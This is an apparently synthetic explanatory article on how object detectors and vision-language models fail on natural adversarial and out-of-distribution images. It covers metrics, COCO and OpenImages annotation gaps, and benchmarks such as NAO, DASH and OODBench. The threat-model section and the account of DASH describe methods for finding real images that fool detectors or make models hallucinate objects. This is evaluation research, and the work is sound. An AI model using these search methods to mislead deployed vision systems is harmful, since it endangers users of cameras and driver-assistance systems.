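# Robustness of object detectors to natural adversarial objects and out-of-distribution inputs

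## Object detectors, their scores and the kinds of unfamiliar input

An object detector is a model that locates and names the objects in an image. It outputs a set of rectangular boxes, each with a class label, such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras rely on such models. Detectors have become accurate on photographs that resemble their training photographs, but they do worse on others. A detector's robustness is the degree to which its accuracy holds up on inputs that differ from its training data. Some errors occur on ordinary photographs in which a person identifies the object at once, but the detector gives it a wrong label with high confidence. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered several thousand such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, including one in which a detector labelled a shark as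 an airplane.

### From an image to a set of boxes

Most current detectors are neural networks with three parts. The backbone converts the image into a grid of numerical features. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to larger patterns. The neck combines features from several resolutions so the model can detect both a distant pedestrian and a nearby bus in the same image. The head turns the combined features into boxes, labels and scores. This layout suits very different jobs. *Pan-Arctic Permafrost Landform and Human-built Infrastructure Feature Detection with Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to frozen ground and buildings in the Arctic. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on a large image collection, then train the detector on images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes.

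Detectors differ mostly in how they produce candidate boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the work into two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature grid and evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position, covering three sizes and three shapes. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 anchors per image. For each anchor, the network outputs a correction to the box and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any training class or only background. The second stage labels and refines the highest-scoring of these boxes, called proposals, using as few as 300 per image.

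When a detector is trained to score objectness, an anchor counts as an object mainly if it strongly overlaps an annotated box, and as background if it overlaps every annotated box only slightly. An unannotated object therefore counts as background during training, even if it is clearly visible.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the best-known family, originally divided the image into a grid and predicted boxes and class probabilities for the whole grid in a single pass. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes this as turning detection into one regression problem, which made it fast enough for robots. The early versions gave up some accuracy for this speed.

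Both designs tend to put several overlapping boxes on the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount (usually only those with the same label), and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Because this step only compares boxes with one another, it does not remove a lone confident box on the wrong object.

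In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) removed both the anchors and the clean-up of duplicate boxes. Their model, DETR, passes the backbone's features to a transformer, a type of network in which every element can influence every other. The transformer also receives a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, which far outnumber the objects in a typical image. Each query produces one box with either a class label or the special label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing with the best overall match in predicted class probability and box fit. The remaining queries learn to predict "no object", so a second box on the same object counts as an error and the model learns not to produce it. The original DETR needed very long training and did poorly on small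 objects.

The designs have since moved closer together. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), from the company behind recent YOLO models, traces a line of transformer detectors that now run in real time. YOLO26 itself works without non-maximum suppression, according to *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026). The standard version of each design can still express "nothing here", whether as background, "no object" or a low score, but none has an output that means "an object, but of some other class".

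A detector outputs many boxes with low scores, and its users discard those below a confidence threshold. This threshold varies widely. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks detectors at a threshold of 0.01, which keeps nearly every box, whereas *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) cites a real-time system that keeps only boxes scoring at least 0.8. Raising the threshold removes low-scoring false alarms but doesn't help with an error that scores 0.9, which is why research on robustness focuses heavily on confident errors.

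### Scoring a detector

To score a detector one first has to decide when a predicted box P fits an annotated box T. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5, because the overlap is two thirds of a box's area and the two boxes together cover four thirds.

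A prediction is a true positive (TP) if it has the right label and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 0.5. Each annotated object can match only one prediction. Every other prediction is a false positive (FP), and every annotated object left without a match is a false negative (FN). Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold never reduces recall and often raises it, but usually lowers precision.

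Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number per class. The evaluator collects the detector's boxes for that class from all test images, sorts them by confidence, and walks down the list, computing precision and recall after each box. At each of a series of fixed recall levels r, the evaluator records p(r), the highest precision that the detector reaches at recall r or above. Taking the maximum smooths out the jagged curve. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out the version that has become standard, with 101 recall levels:

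AP = (1/101) × Σ p(r), for r = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1

Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all C classes and over ten IoU thresholds t, from a lenient 0.50 to a very strict 0.95:

mAP = (1/10C) × Σ AP(c, t), for every class c and t = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Many papers call this final average "AP" and multiply it by 100, so "60 AP" means an mAP of 0.60. An older convention from the Pascal VOC benchmark uses 11 recall levels and a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so its numbers are not comparable with the newer ones.

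A small example shows what earns a high score. Suppose a test set contains four airplanes, and the detector finds all four with boxes tight enough to pass at every IoU threshold. It also labels two other things "airplane", with higher confidence than any of the four correct detections.

| Rank by confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false positive | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |
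| 2 | false positive | 0/2 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | true positive | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | true positive | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | true positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | true positive | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1.00 |

Precision is highest at full recall, so p(r) is 4/6 at every recall level and the AP is 0.67. (Without the smoothing rule, averaging the precision at the four true positives would give 0.525.) If the two errors had ranked last, the AP would be 1, because a false positive lowers the score only if it outranks a correct detection. A threshold would not help this detector in use either, because any cut-off that removes the two errors also removes all four airplanes.

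More generally, if a detector finds all n true objects of a class but k false positives outrank them, the AP is n/(n + k). With 4 real airplanes, all detected, and 36 higher-scoring false positives, the AP is 0.10. The AP of a class therefore depends on how many real members of the class the test set contains, as well as on how the detector behaves, which matters when comparing mAP across two test sets.

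The effect of a wrong label on a detector's scores also depends on whether the object belongs to one of the detector's classes. A car labelled "motorcycle" counts as a false positive for motorcycles and, unless another box labels it correctly, as a missed car. If sharks are not among the classes, a shark labelled "airplane" lowers only the airplane score, because shark recall is not measured.

### COCO, OpenImages and the missing fish

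The class list and photographs behind most of these scores come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), which Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). Datasets at the time favoured tidy, centred views of single objects, but they wanted everyday scenes with clutter and partly hidden objects. Searching the photo site Flickr for "dog" mostly returns portraits of dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got messier pictures, often with other objects that weren't in the search.

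Lin and colleagues chose the class list more haphazardly. They began with the classes of Pascal VOC and a list of frequent words for visible things, then asked children aged four to eight to name what was around them, indoors and out. This gave them 272 candidates. They voted on how common and useful each was, and dropped those for which they could not easily collect 5,000 examples. They ended with 91 classes, of which the detection benchmark uses 80. The benchmark has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images.

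Scores on COCO have kept rising. Robinson and colleagues reported an mAP above 0.60, which they believed was a first for a real-time detector. *GTR* (2026) reports 0.594 for its largest real-time model, or 0.562 without extra training on a second detection dataset. Robinson and colleagues also argue that the field has tuned its detectors to COCO through choices of architecture and training schedule, and that popular models such as YOLOv8 transfer poorly to datasets with other characteristics. They have a competing product, but the concern is reasonable for any benchmark used for more than a decade.

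COCO's 80 classes do not include fish, which leaves a COCO-trained detector with two gaps. The first is in the labels. The head computes a score for each of the 80 classes and has no output for "fish", so the best the detector can do with a fish is return no box. The second is in the training images. As Lau and colleagues point out, a dataset collected without a fish class contains few underwater photographs, so the detector has little chance to learn that a finned shape in blue water should count as background. One fish in their collection was detected as a bird.

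Pre-training on a wider range of images may make fewer objects visually unfamiliar to a detector, but it does not add to the classes the detector can output. The backbone that Robinson and colleagues use was pre-trained on a large and varied image collection and may well have processed many photographs of fish, yet a head with 80 classes still cannot output the word "fish". Open-vocabulary detectors avoid this limit by accepting class names as text when they run, so a user can ask for "fish". Robinson and colleagues note that these models also perform poorly on classes that were rare in their pre-training.

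Testing a COCO detector on fish, moths or coins requires photographs from outside COCO. OpenImages is a common choice. Its training set has about 1.9 million images and 15.8 million boxes across 600 classes, but the boxes are not exhaustive. Annotators first recorded which classes were present in an image, then drew boxes only for the classes they had recorded. Lau and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a horse and a pig in which only the horse was recorded, so the pig has no box. A correct detection of the pig would then count as a false positive. Precision computed directly on such annotations can therefore be very inaccurate, and a raw count of a detector's "errors" on OpenImages includes the annotators' omissions as well as the detector's own mistakes.

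### Four kinds of difficult input

Tests of robustness use at least four kinds of input, and a good score on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Crafted adversarial perturbations are changes that an attacker computes to make a model fail. Typically, the attacker alters a photograph of, say, a bus by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the detector no longer detects the bus. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes a physical variant in which the attacker puts a printed patch or sticker on the object.

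Synthetic corruptions also alter the image, such as by adding blur to a street scene, but they aren't designed around a particular model. Gupta and Passerone use the example of ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to test image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. COCO-C does the same for detectors. Researchers like such tests because the original boxes remain valid and every corrupted image can be compared with its clean version.

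Appearance shift is a change in how known classes look, where a known class is one the detector was trained to label. A dog in a pencil sketch is one example, and real fog is another. Fog added by software is a synthetic corruption, even if the picture looks much like one taken in real fog.

Unknown objects belong to none of the training classes. The shark is one for any detector trained on COCO.

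The correct response to an unknown object differs from the correct response to the other kinds of unfamiliar input. A detector should still draw a box with the right label around a bus with a faint pattern, a blurred car or a sketched dog, so a tester can measure both recall and precision. It should draw no box around the shark, or give it a separate "unknown" label if it has one. A detector that drew fewer boxes on all inputs would do better on sharks but worse on sketched dogs, and a single robustness figure can hide this trade-off.

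Researchers use "out-of-distribution" both for known classes with an unfamiliar appearance and for unknown objects, which tends to hide the difference between them. Gupta and Passerone distinguish covariate shift, roughly a change in appearance, from semantic shift, the arrival of new classes, but many papers do not. In their examples, Lau and colleagues mark the shark and the coin as out-of-distribution but not the car, because COCO has a car class. Yet they also apply the term to all of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers but show only known classes. Robinson and colleagues use it mainly for unfamiliar classes. With recent models, it is also unclear whether the distribution is the backbone's pre-training images or the much smaller set of images labelled with boxes.

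A natural adversarial object is an object in an unaltered photograph that people identify easily and a detector gets wrong with high confidence. It can be an unknown object, such as the shark labeled as an airplane, or belong to a known class, such as a car labeled as a motorcycle. The car is best treated as a case of appearance shift, though this is partly an inference from the error. The picture presumably differs in some way from those of cars in COCO, but we can't tell how from the wrong label alone.

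### An attacker who only has to choose a photograph

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and has access to. Gupta and Passerone sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate which pixel changes will do the most damage. A grey-box attacker lacks these and trains a substitute model on the available data, hoping that inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the target. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and study the outputs. All three normally manufacture an input, so they need control over the pixels or over something in front of the camera.

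Lau and colleagues point to a less demanding route, which is to find an ordinary photograph on which the detector already fails and submit it unaltered. The attacker does not need access to the weights or any image editing, but does need a way to submit the picture to the detector, such as an upload form, and a way to find a picture that works. The attacker can test candidates on the target or screen them with a public detector and hope that the errors carry over. That hope has some basis, since the photographs that Lau and colleagues selected with one detector also lowered the scores of others. Defences that look for traces of tampering do not help, because the photograph has not been altered.

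An attacker who can only choose among existing images gives up the ability to start from any picture and aim for a particular wrong label, as someone who computes perturbations can. They are limited to the failures that already exist. For example, a photograph of a shark that the detector labels an airplane is of little use to someone who needs the detector to miss the truck in one specific photograph.

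The same failure can happen without an attacker, and for most users this is probably the more pressing case. An underwater camera will film sharks without anyone planning it. Robinson and colleagues advise against training a self-driving car's person detector on upside-down images, because it might then mistake reflections in puddles for people.

The two situations call for different evidence. An attacker may need only one usable photograph to do harm, so a collection of known failures is directly informative. For a camera that records whatever comes past, the risk depends on how often such objects appear and how often the detector gets them wrong. Photographs chosen because a detector failed on them cannot be used to estimate either rate.

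## How test sets are built from a model's own mistakes

### Photographs that a classifier got wrong

In computer vision, building test sets from a model's errors goes back to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The paper concerns image classifiers and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ordinary test photographs can be too easy, because a classifier can often get the label from a shortcut, such as the green pasture behind a cow. They therefore kept only the photographs that a classifier got wrong. Language researchers had already filtered test sets in a similar way, but less strictly, removing only the easiest examples.

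ImageNet-A, the first of the two sets, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring error, like labeling a Persian cat "candle", rather than a small one, like mixing up two breeds of terrier. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a site where users identify wildlife, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo, with users' tags serving as provisional labels. Two variants of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, then processed ten crops of each photograph. A photograph stayed only if both variants got every crop wrong and gave the correct class no more than 15% confidence.

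Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up often, so Hendrycks and colleagues capped each one at 15 images. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list picked clear photographs that showed a single class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the cap, and the students chose 80. They could have chosen hundreds more with more time. The finished set has 7,500 images.

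The 15% rule limits ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class but sets no minimum for its confidence in a wrong one. A photograph therefore also qualifies if the model spread its confidence thinly over many wrong classes, so under the original rules ImageNet-A contains both high-confidence and low-confidence errors. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) instead describes the filter as deleting low-confidence errors.

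The second set, ImageNet-O, contains images of objects outside the 1,000 standard classes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a larger version of the collection, and removed everything that belonged to those classes. They then kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, and again selected clear ones by hand, 2,000 in all. A classifier trained on the standard classes has no correct label to give for these images, so the test measures whether its confidence is lower on them than on ordinary ones. ImageNet-A shows known classes and is scored by how many labels the classifier gets right.

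The method is useful because the photographs are also hard for classifiers other than ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to select the photographs, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. The best vision transformer tested reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A. The researchers estimated their graduate students' accuracy at roughly 90%, so most of the photographs are recognizable, at least to people who have memorized the class list.

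### From 1.9 million photographs to 7,934

Lau and colleagues applied the idea to object detectors with their dataset Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO). A detector's errors are harder to verify than a classifier's. An ImageNet-A photograph has one subject and one label, but a detector may return a dozen boxes for a street scene, and deciding which are wrong requires knowing everything in the picture.

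Their source model, the model whose errors select the images, was EfficientDet-D7, a one-stage detector trained on COCO. It had the highest COCO score of the seven detectors that they went on to test. They ran it on photographs from the OpenImages training set and looked for detections with a confidence above 0.8 that disagreed with the existing annotations in one of two ways:

- A hard false positive has no annotated box that it overlaps with an IoU above 0.5.
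- An "egregiously misclassified" object does overlap an annotated box with an IoU above 0.5, but the detector gives it a different class.

This search found 43,860 images with at least one such detection. In a first round of checks, annotators decided whether the object in the box belonged to the class that OpenImages or the detector had assigned. They also judged whether the box fitted the object, whether the object was blurry, whether something stood in front of it, and whether it was only a depiction, such as a drawing or a picture on a billboard. Five people judged each image, and the majority decided. Of the images checked, 7,934 (18.1%) passed.

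The extra questions remove different kinds of weak candidates. If the detector draws a box around only the front third of a bus, the IoU with the whole bus is about 0.33, so a correct "bus" label counts as a hard false positive until someone notices that the box is too small. A billboard with an airplane on it can produce an "airplane" detection that many people would accept. People may also disagree about blurred and half-hidden objects, and the set is supposed to contain only errors that are obvious to a person.

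In a second round, annotators drew boxes around every object from the 80 COCO classes in the images that passed, using the OpenImages boxes as a starting point. Reviewers then corrected these boxes and added missing ones. Where the two groups disagreed, the reviewer's version was used. Lau and colleagues could not reuse the OpenImages annotations as is, because they are incomplete and the OpenImages and COCO classes do not correspond one to one.

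The shark labelled "airplane" shows how the rules work on a single photograph. Lau and colleagues do not give its confidence score or its votes, but its presence in the set determines most of the path:

1. EfficientDet-D7 must have drawn an "airplane" box with a confidence above 0.8.
2. If OpenImages had a box on the shark, the detection qualified as a misclassified object. If it had none, the detection qualified as a hard false positive.
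3. In the first round, the majority must have agreed that the object was not an airplane, that the box fitted, and that this was a real shark in plain view. A shark painted on a wall would have dropped out here.
4. In the second round, the shark got no box, because COCO has no class for it. A diver beside it would have got a "person" box.

In the finished set, the "airplane" detection therefore matches no annotated object and counts as a false positive. A photograph that shows only the shark has no annotated objects, so detections in it can only lower a detector's score.

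Photographs of this kind help explain why NAO averages only about 1.3 annotated objects per image (9,943 in total), compared with 7.4 in COCO's validation set. This difference makes average precision on the two datasets hard to compare. More than a third of NAO's objects (3,551) are people, and the next most common are cups (1,366) and cars (707).

Lau and colleagues propose a second score that ignores detections on objects outside the 80 classes. Calculating it requires knowing where the shark is, which the second round does not record. The positions presumably come from the OpenImages boxes or the first round, but the paper doesn't specify.

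The counts above come from the preprint. A workshop version of the paper reports 7,936 images and 13,604 objects. That is nearly the same number of images but 37% more objects, so the boxes probably changed far more than the choice of photographs. Added boxes can turn false positives into correct detections and can also create new misses, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

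### Why apparent errors need checking

Without the laborious first round of voting, a large part of the set could have consisted of correct detections of objects that have no box in OpenImages, like the pig beside the horse. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators only confirmed or rejected candidate labels, so they could miss a class that no one asked them about. For the easy classes, which included those that later got boxes, a single trained Google annotator decided, so one mistake could also leave an object without a box. For crowdsourced answers, the majority of seven people decided.

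Collecting the cases where a detector disagrees with incomplete annotations also collects objects the annotators missed, and these can outnumber the detector's real errors. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 confident boxes, of which 980 are correct, and the annotators overlooked 5% of the objects. Then 49 of the correct boxes have no matching annotation and are collected along with the 20 real errors, so about 70% of the apparent errors are the annotators' omissions. A better detector raises this proportion, because it makes fewer real errors while the omissions remain.

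The same effect occurs in real data. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-examined answers to POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is present in a COCO photograph. It looked at the 137 cases in which the model PaliGemma answered "yes" and the COCO annotations implied "no". The object was visible in 25.5% of these photographs, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half of the alleged errors were clearly errors. The share of spurious errors is probably larger with OpenImages than with COCO, whose annotators were meant to box every object of the 80 classes.

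Five votes per image are a reasonable safeguard. If each annotator were independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five would be wrong just under 1% of the time. Their errors are probably not independent, since a photograph that confuses one annotator tends to confuse the others, but the questions about blur and occlusion remove many such photographs.

The 18.1% pass rate understates the share of EfficientDet-D7's apparent errors that were real. The rejected images include annotation errors, badly fitting boxes and depictions, but also genuine errors on objects that were blurry or partly hidden. Lau and colleagues do not report how many fall into each group. If the detector ran on all of the roughly 1.9 million OpenImages training photographs, at least about 0.4% of them contain a confident error on an object in plain view. The true error rate for OpenImages must be higher, because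 the filters also discarded genuine errors. The rate could be very different for a camera on a road or a seabed.

### Missed objects

Lau and colleagues left out one class of error, objects that the detector fails to find, because such misses are common, especially in crowded scenes. If misses counted, a photograph of a packed stadium would qualify if the detector missed a single person, and the set would fill up with photographs of crowds.

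That is a fair reason to leave out most misses, but not all of them. Failing to detect a pedestrian who stands alone on an empty road is as striking an error as the shark, and a more dangerous one for a driver-assistance system. Such misses would also be easier to verify on OpenImages than false positives. A missing annotation can make a correct detection look like a false positive, but an object with an annotated box and no detection is nearly always a real miss.

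The exclusion affects which photographs are chosen, not how detectors are scored. Annotators box every COCO object in the second round, so a detector that overlooks a person in an NAO photograph loses recall. But each photograph was chosen because EfficientDet-D7 drew a confident wrong box in it, and none was chosen because a detector missed an object. A detector that returned very few boxes could avoid most of the errors that NAO was built to expose.

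NAO also treats each error separately and includes no search for similar photographs. Its selection rules do not distinguish between a one-off error, such as a single shark photograph labelled "airplane", and one of thousands of shark photographs that would all fail in the same way.

### DASH: searching the web for groups of errors

DASH aims to find such groups for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Augustin and colleagues searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for photographs on which a model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that is not there. They did this for 380 kinds of object.

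A random search of that size would be hopeless, so DASH begins with 50 queries per object. In the simpler variant, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a water cannon, it might describe a fireboat. In the other variant, an image generator produces pictures that DASH adjusts until they mislead the model under test. The adjustment minimises

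L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object))

where p(yes) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes", and p(object) is the confidence of a separate object detector, OWLv2, that the object is in the picture. The first term is small when the model is fooled. The second is small when the detector finds no such object, which keeps the generator from simply painting one in.

DASH uses these generated pictures only as search queries. For each one, it retrieves the 20 most similar real images, up to 1,000 per object, and keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the detector's confidence stays below 0.1. It then retrieves 50 more neighbours of each kept image, removes near-duplicates, applies the same two tests, and groups the remaining images into clusters. A cluster is evidence that the error recurs on similar photographs. Some clusters are easy to explain, such as fireboats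 for "water cannon". Others are odd, such as the pictures of beads for which PaliGemma answered "yes" to "leopard", possibly, as Augustin and colleagues suggest, because beads with a leopard pattern exist.

Searching three models this way produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, without human labels. The set is over a hundred times the size of NAO. Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images for each of the 380 objects in the PaliGemma search that used generated pictures. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. This is a good result for an automatic method, and the images are much cleaner than the alleged errors on POPE.

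DASH relies on an object detector, OWLv2, to confirm that the object is absent, so the detector's mistakes affect which images enter the set. When OWLv2 misses an object that is there, DASH records a vision-language model's correct answer as an error, which accounts for the 5.2%. When OWLv2 detects an object that isn't there, DASH discards the photograph. For example, if a vision-language model and OWLv2 both mistook a shark for an airplane, the picture would not appear in the collection. Because DASH excludes these shared errors, it provides little evidence about whether detectors and vision-language models fail on the same photographs. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their strict threshold excludes usable images and may limit the method for the most advanced models.

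Images found using one model also led other models to answer "yes" wrongly, at average rates ranging from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for one version of Prismatic, a research model. Part of this difference is because some models answer "yes" more readily in general, since among otherwise similar models, those with higher rates also tended to recognise more objects that were present.

Augustin and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from this material. They kept images that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, neither of which had guided the search, and required two people to agree that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images for 70 objects, with 3 to 50 images per object. They report adding an equal number of photographs that do show the object, but their stated total of 2,642 is 40 fewer than this implies. Four models that had no part in the selection correctly answered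 "no" on 41% to 77% of the images without the object. On POPE, three of these models scored about 95% or more, and the fourth scored 93% on the questions it validly answered.

### OODBench: objects that are present but hard to recognise

*OODBench*, by Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), comes closer to covering the errors that NAO and DASH leave out. It also tests vision-language models, but on objects that are in the picture. The photographs come from COCO, LVIS (which has many more classes) and two driving datasets, nuScenes and Cityscapes. All four datasets are already annotated, so no one has to establish that an object is there.

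The source models are CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a piece of text fits an image. For an image x and a class c that the annotators marked as present, let S(x, c) be this score. The pair counts as out-of-distribution if

S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other class c′.

The first condition selects objects that the scoring model barely detects, and the second selects objects whose class scores lower than another class. Taken literally, the second condition is very broad. In a street scene with a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, only one can have the top score, so the other two qualify even if they are perfectly clear.

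The "simple" part of the benchmark contains pairs that only one of the two scoring models selects, and the "hard" part contains pairs that both select. The procedure yielded about 77,000 yes-or-no samples. Lin, Bai and colleagues randomly kept about 40,000 of them, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Each pair comes with two questions, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92% on ordinary pairs and 65% on hard ones.

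NAO relies on one source model, but requiring two to agree works better. When Lin, Bai and colleagues selected pairs with a single scoring model, the pairs were easier for the tested models. Adding a third scoring model did not make them harder. The choice of scoring models mattered little, as using two other combinations changed the accuracy of four tested models on COCO images by at most about 2 percentage points.

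OODBench uses much less human checking than NAO. Lin, Bai and colleagues describe their method as mostly automatic, with minimal human verification that consists of inspecting samples. The risk differs from the one in NAO because the annotations already establish that the object is present, but not that a person would notice it. A traffic cone a few pixels high can have a correct box and still be invisible to anyone who glances at the picture. NAO's questions about blur and occlusion would catch many such cases. If OODBench's inspectors miss them, some of the benchmark's "errors" are ones that people would make too.

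It is also debatable whether these objects are out-of-distribution. To support the claim that they are, Lin, Bai and colleagues applied their selection rules to COCO's training images and checked whether the training text of 50 open models mentioned the selected objects. They conclude that the text did so for at most 5% of the pairs in 49 of the models, and for at most 2% in 27. This is good evidence that captions and similar training text tend to omit such objects, but it does not show that the objects look unusual. An ordinary chair at the edge of a wedding photograph could be selected, although it is neither an unknown object nor a known one with a changed appearance.

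## What detectors scored on Natural Adversarial Objects

Lau and colleagues ran seven COCO-trained detectors on NAO, and all seven scored well below their listed COCO results. EfficientDet-D7, the source model, fell from 53.4 to 13.6 mAP (out of 100), a relative loss of 74.5%. That loss combines several effects, and only some of them concern the detector's robustness.

### Two ways to count the shark

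Lau and colleagues report two versions of mAP. One, overall mAP, is the standard COCO calculation, which counts the shark labelled "airplane" as an error.

The other version, called "mAP without out-of-distribution objects", does not count a detection as a false positive if it matches an object outside the 80 classes. A car labelled "motorcycle" still counts as an error, because cars are a known class. If the two errors that outranked four airplanes in the earlier example were both detections of sharks, the average precision would be 0.67 under the overall version and 1 under this one.

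| Detector | COCO mAP | NAO mAP | Loss relative to COCO | NAO mAP, unknown objects excused | NAO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36.3% | 22.8 | 41.4 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 71.7% | 19.5 | 37.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 69.7% | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Mask R-CNN R50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 59.9% | 24.6 | 43.8 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 70.6% | 25.4 | 40.2 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 69.6% | 29.6 | 42.7 |
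| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 74.5% | 26.6 | 40.8 |

The COCO scores are for the validation set, except for YOLOv3, which has only a test-set score. The last column is mean average recall, which averages recall over classes and normally over the same ten IoU thresholds as mAP.

No NAO scores for newer detectors seem to have been published. HyperAI's online leaderboard, *Object Detection On Nao*, lists only these seven, and the most recent belong to a family first published in 2019. We therefore don't know how today's detectors would do, including those that score above 60 on COCO. Anyone who tests one should state which photographs they used, because the NAO download has 7,660 images in a training split and only 134 in the test split, according to Dataset Ninja, a site that republishes datasets with statistics.

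### How much of the loss comes from unknown objects

EfficientDet-D7 scored 39.8 points lower on NAO than on COCO. Ignoring its errors on unknown objects, such as sharks and coins, raises its NAO score from 13.6 to 26.6. On a simple reading, those errors account for 13 of the 39.8 points, or about a third, leaving a gap of 26.8 points.

This split is rough, because the effect of removing one kind of error on average precision depends on which other errors remain. Suppose a detector finds all four real members of a class, but ranks eight false positives above them, four on unknown objects and four on known ones. Its average precision is 4/12, or 0.33. Ignoring the false positives on unknown objects raises it to 4/8, a gain of 0.17. If the four errors on known objects were already fixed, the same change would raise it from 0.50 to 1, a gain of 0.50. D7's 13-point gain was measured with all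 its other errors still in place, and could be much larger without them.

Another reason 13 may be too low is that the evaluator can ignore a detection on an unknown object only if that object has a box to match. If these boxes came from OpenImages, some sharks would have had none, and detections on them would still have counted as errors.

The total loss also depends on the annotations. The workshop version of Lau and colleagues' paper gives D7's loss as 68.3%, which implies an NAO score of about 16.9 if the COCO score is again 53.4. That loss was measured on 13,604 annotated objects, whereas the preprint's 74.5% was measured on 9,943 objects in almost the same photographs. Other sources also differ on the count. Kim (2022), in *How to Identify a Model's Vulnerabilities to Natural Adversarial Objects*, still gave 9,943 in early April 2022, while Dataset Ninja counts 13,604 in the version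 dated 20 April. For anyone using the current download, 68.3% is probably the right comparison, although Dataset Ninja quotes 74.5% next to the larger count.

The two losses differ by 6.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 points of mAP, presumably because of the extra boxes. The five best detectors in the table differ by less than that, scoring between 12.8 and 15.2 mAP, so small differences in rank on NAO deserve little weight.

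### Faster R-CNN's improbable COCO score

Lau and colleagues conclude that the latest models are no more robust on NAO than older ones. Their main evidence is that D7 scores 13.6 on NAO and the much older Faster R-CNN scores 13.5. Faster R-CNN appears to be the most robust of the seven, since it loses only 36.3% of its COCO score.

That 36.3% is doubtful because it is based on an unusually low COCO score. Faster R-CNN scores 21.2 on COCO, while Mask R-CNN, an extension of it that also outlines each object, scores 37.9. When unknown objects are not counted against it, Faster R-CNN scores 22.8 on NAO. It is implausible that this would be higher than its COCO score, since the NAO photographs were selected for their difficulty.

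The two scores probably belong to different models. Lau and colleagues seem to have taken most of their COCO scores from the literature. Their figures for RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and the three EfficientDets are identical to those in *EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019). The original Faster R-CNN of 2015, which used an old backbone, VGG-16, scored 21.2 on COCO's validation set and 21.5 on its test set. Lau and colleagues list the same two numbers.

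However, they also list 42 million parameters for the model, which matches a later version, *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn* from the widely used neural network library PyTorch. That version has 41.8 million parameters and scores 37.0 on COCO. Their entry for Mask R-CNN matches PyTorch's *maskrcnn_resnet50_fpn* in size and score. If they also tested PyTorch's Faster R-CNN, its loss on NAO is 63.5%, in line with the losses of the other six detectors.

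This is only an inference from matching numbers. It is consistent with *COCO-O* (Mao, 2023), which measured a 55.7% loss for a Faster R-CNN on a different set of unfamiliar images. If most of the COCO scores were copied, the other losses are also less exact than they look, because a published score may come from a different implementation or image size than Lau and colleagues used on NAO.

### The detector that chose the photographs

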